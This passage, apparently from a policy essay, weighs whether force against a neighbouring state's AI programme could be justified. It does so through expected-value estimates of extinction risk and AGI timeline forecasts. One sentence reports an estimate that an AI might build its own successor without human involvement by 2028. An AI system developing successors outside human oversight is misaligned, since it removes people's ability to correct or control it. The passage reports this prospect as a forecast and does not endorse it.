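With no treaty to cite, anyone claiming that Kestria has lost its protection from intervention would usually have to rely on the loosely defined duty of care it owes its neighbours. Luban's exception for rogue states does not cover an accidental loss of control. The case for force therefore rests almost entirely on the size of the danger and on forecasts.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. Suppose that is right, and that an attack on one of the two leading programmes would remove a tenth of the danger, because the other would continue. The attack would save 80 million lives on average. If it also carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would also kill 100 million on average. If every other programme had already stopped, the attack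 might remove half the danger and save 400 million lives. The 10 per cent is based on judgement rather than past cases, and the other figures are invented. Still, they show that a state which bombs its rival while continuing its own programme has a much weaker case than one that has stopped.

The argument that the window for intervention is closing also requires an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI and has suggested that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. In July, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.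 The Decoder reported in May that Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, saw roughly a 60 per cent chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

These forecasts are for different events, and none is for a decisive military advantage, which Patell and Guest think may never be possible. The disagreement still matters to anyone planning an attack. If the decisive capability is more than twenty years away, a strike now would destroy chips that will be obsolete long before then, and there is plenty of time to negotiate. If it is two years away, a strike might gain a few months while the company rebuilt its data centres or rented others. Finding out where the chips are and agreeing on inspections would be useful either way, and a government that later wanted to justify force would need the information.
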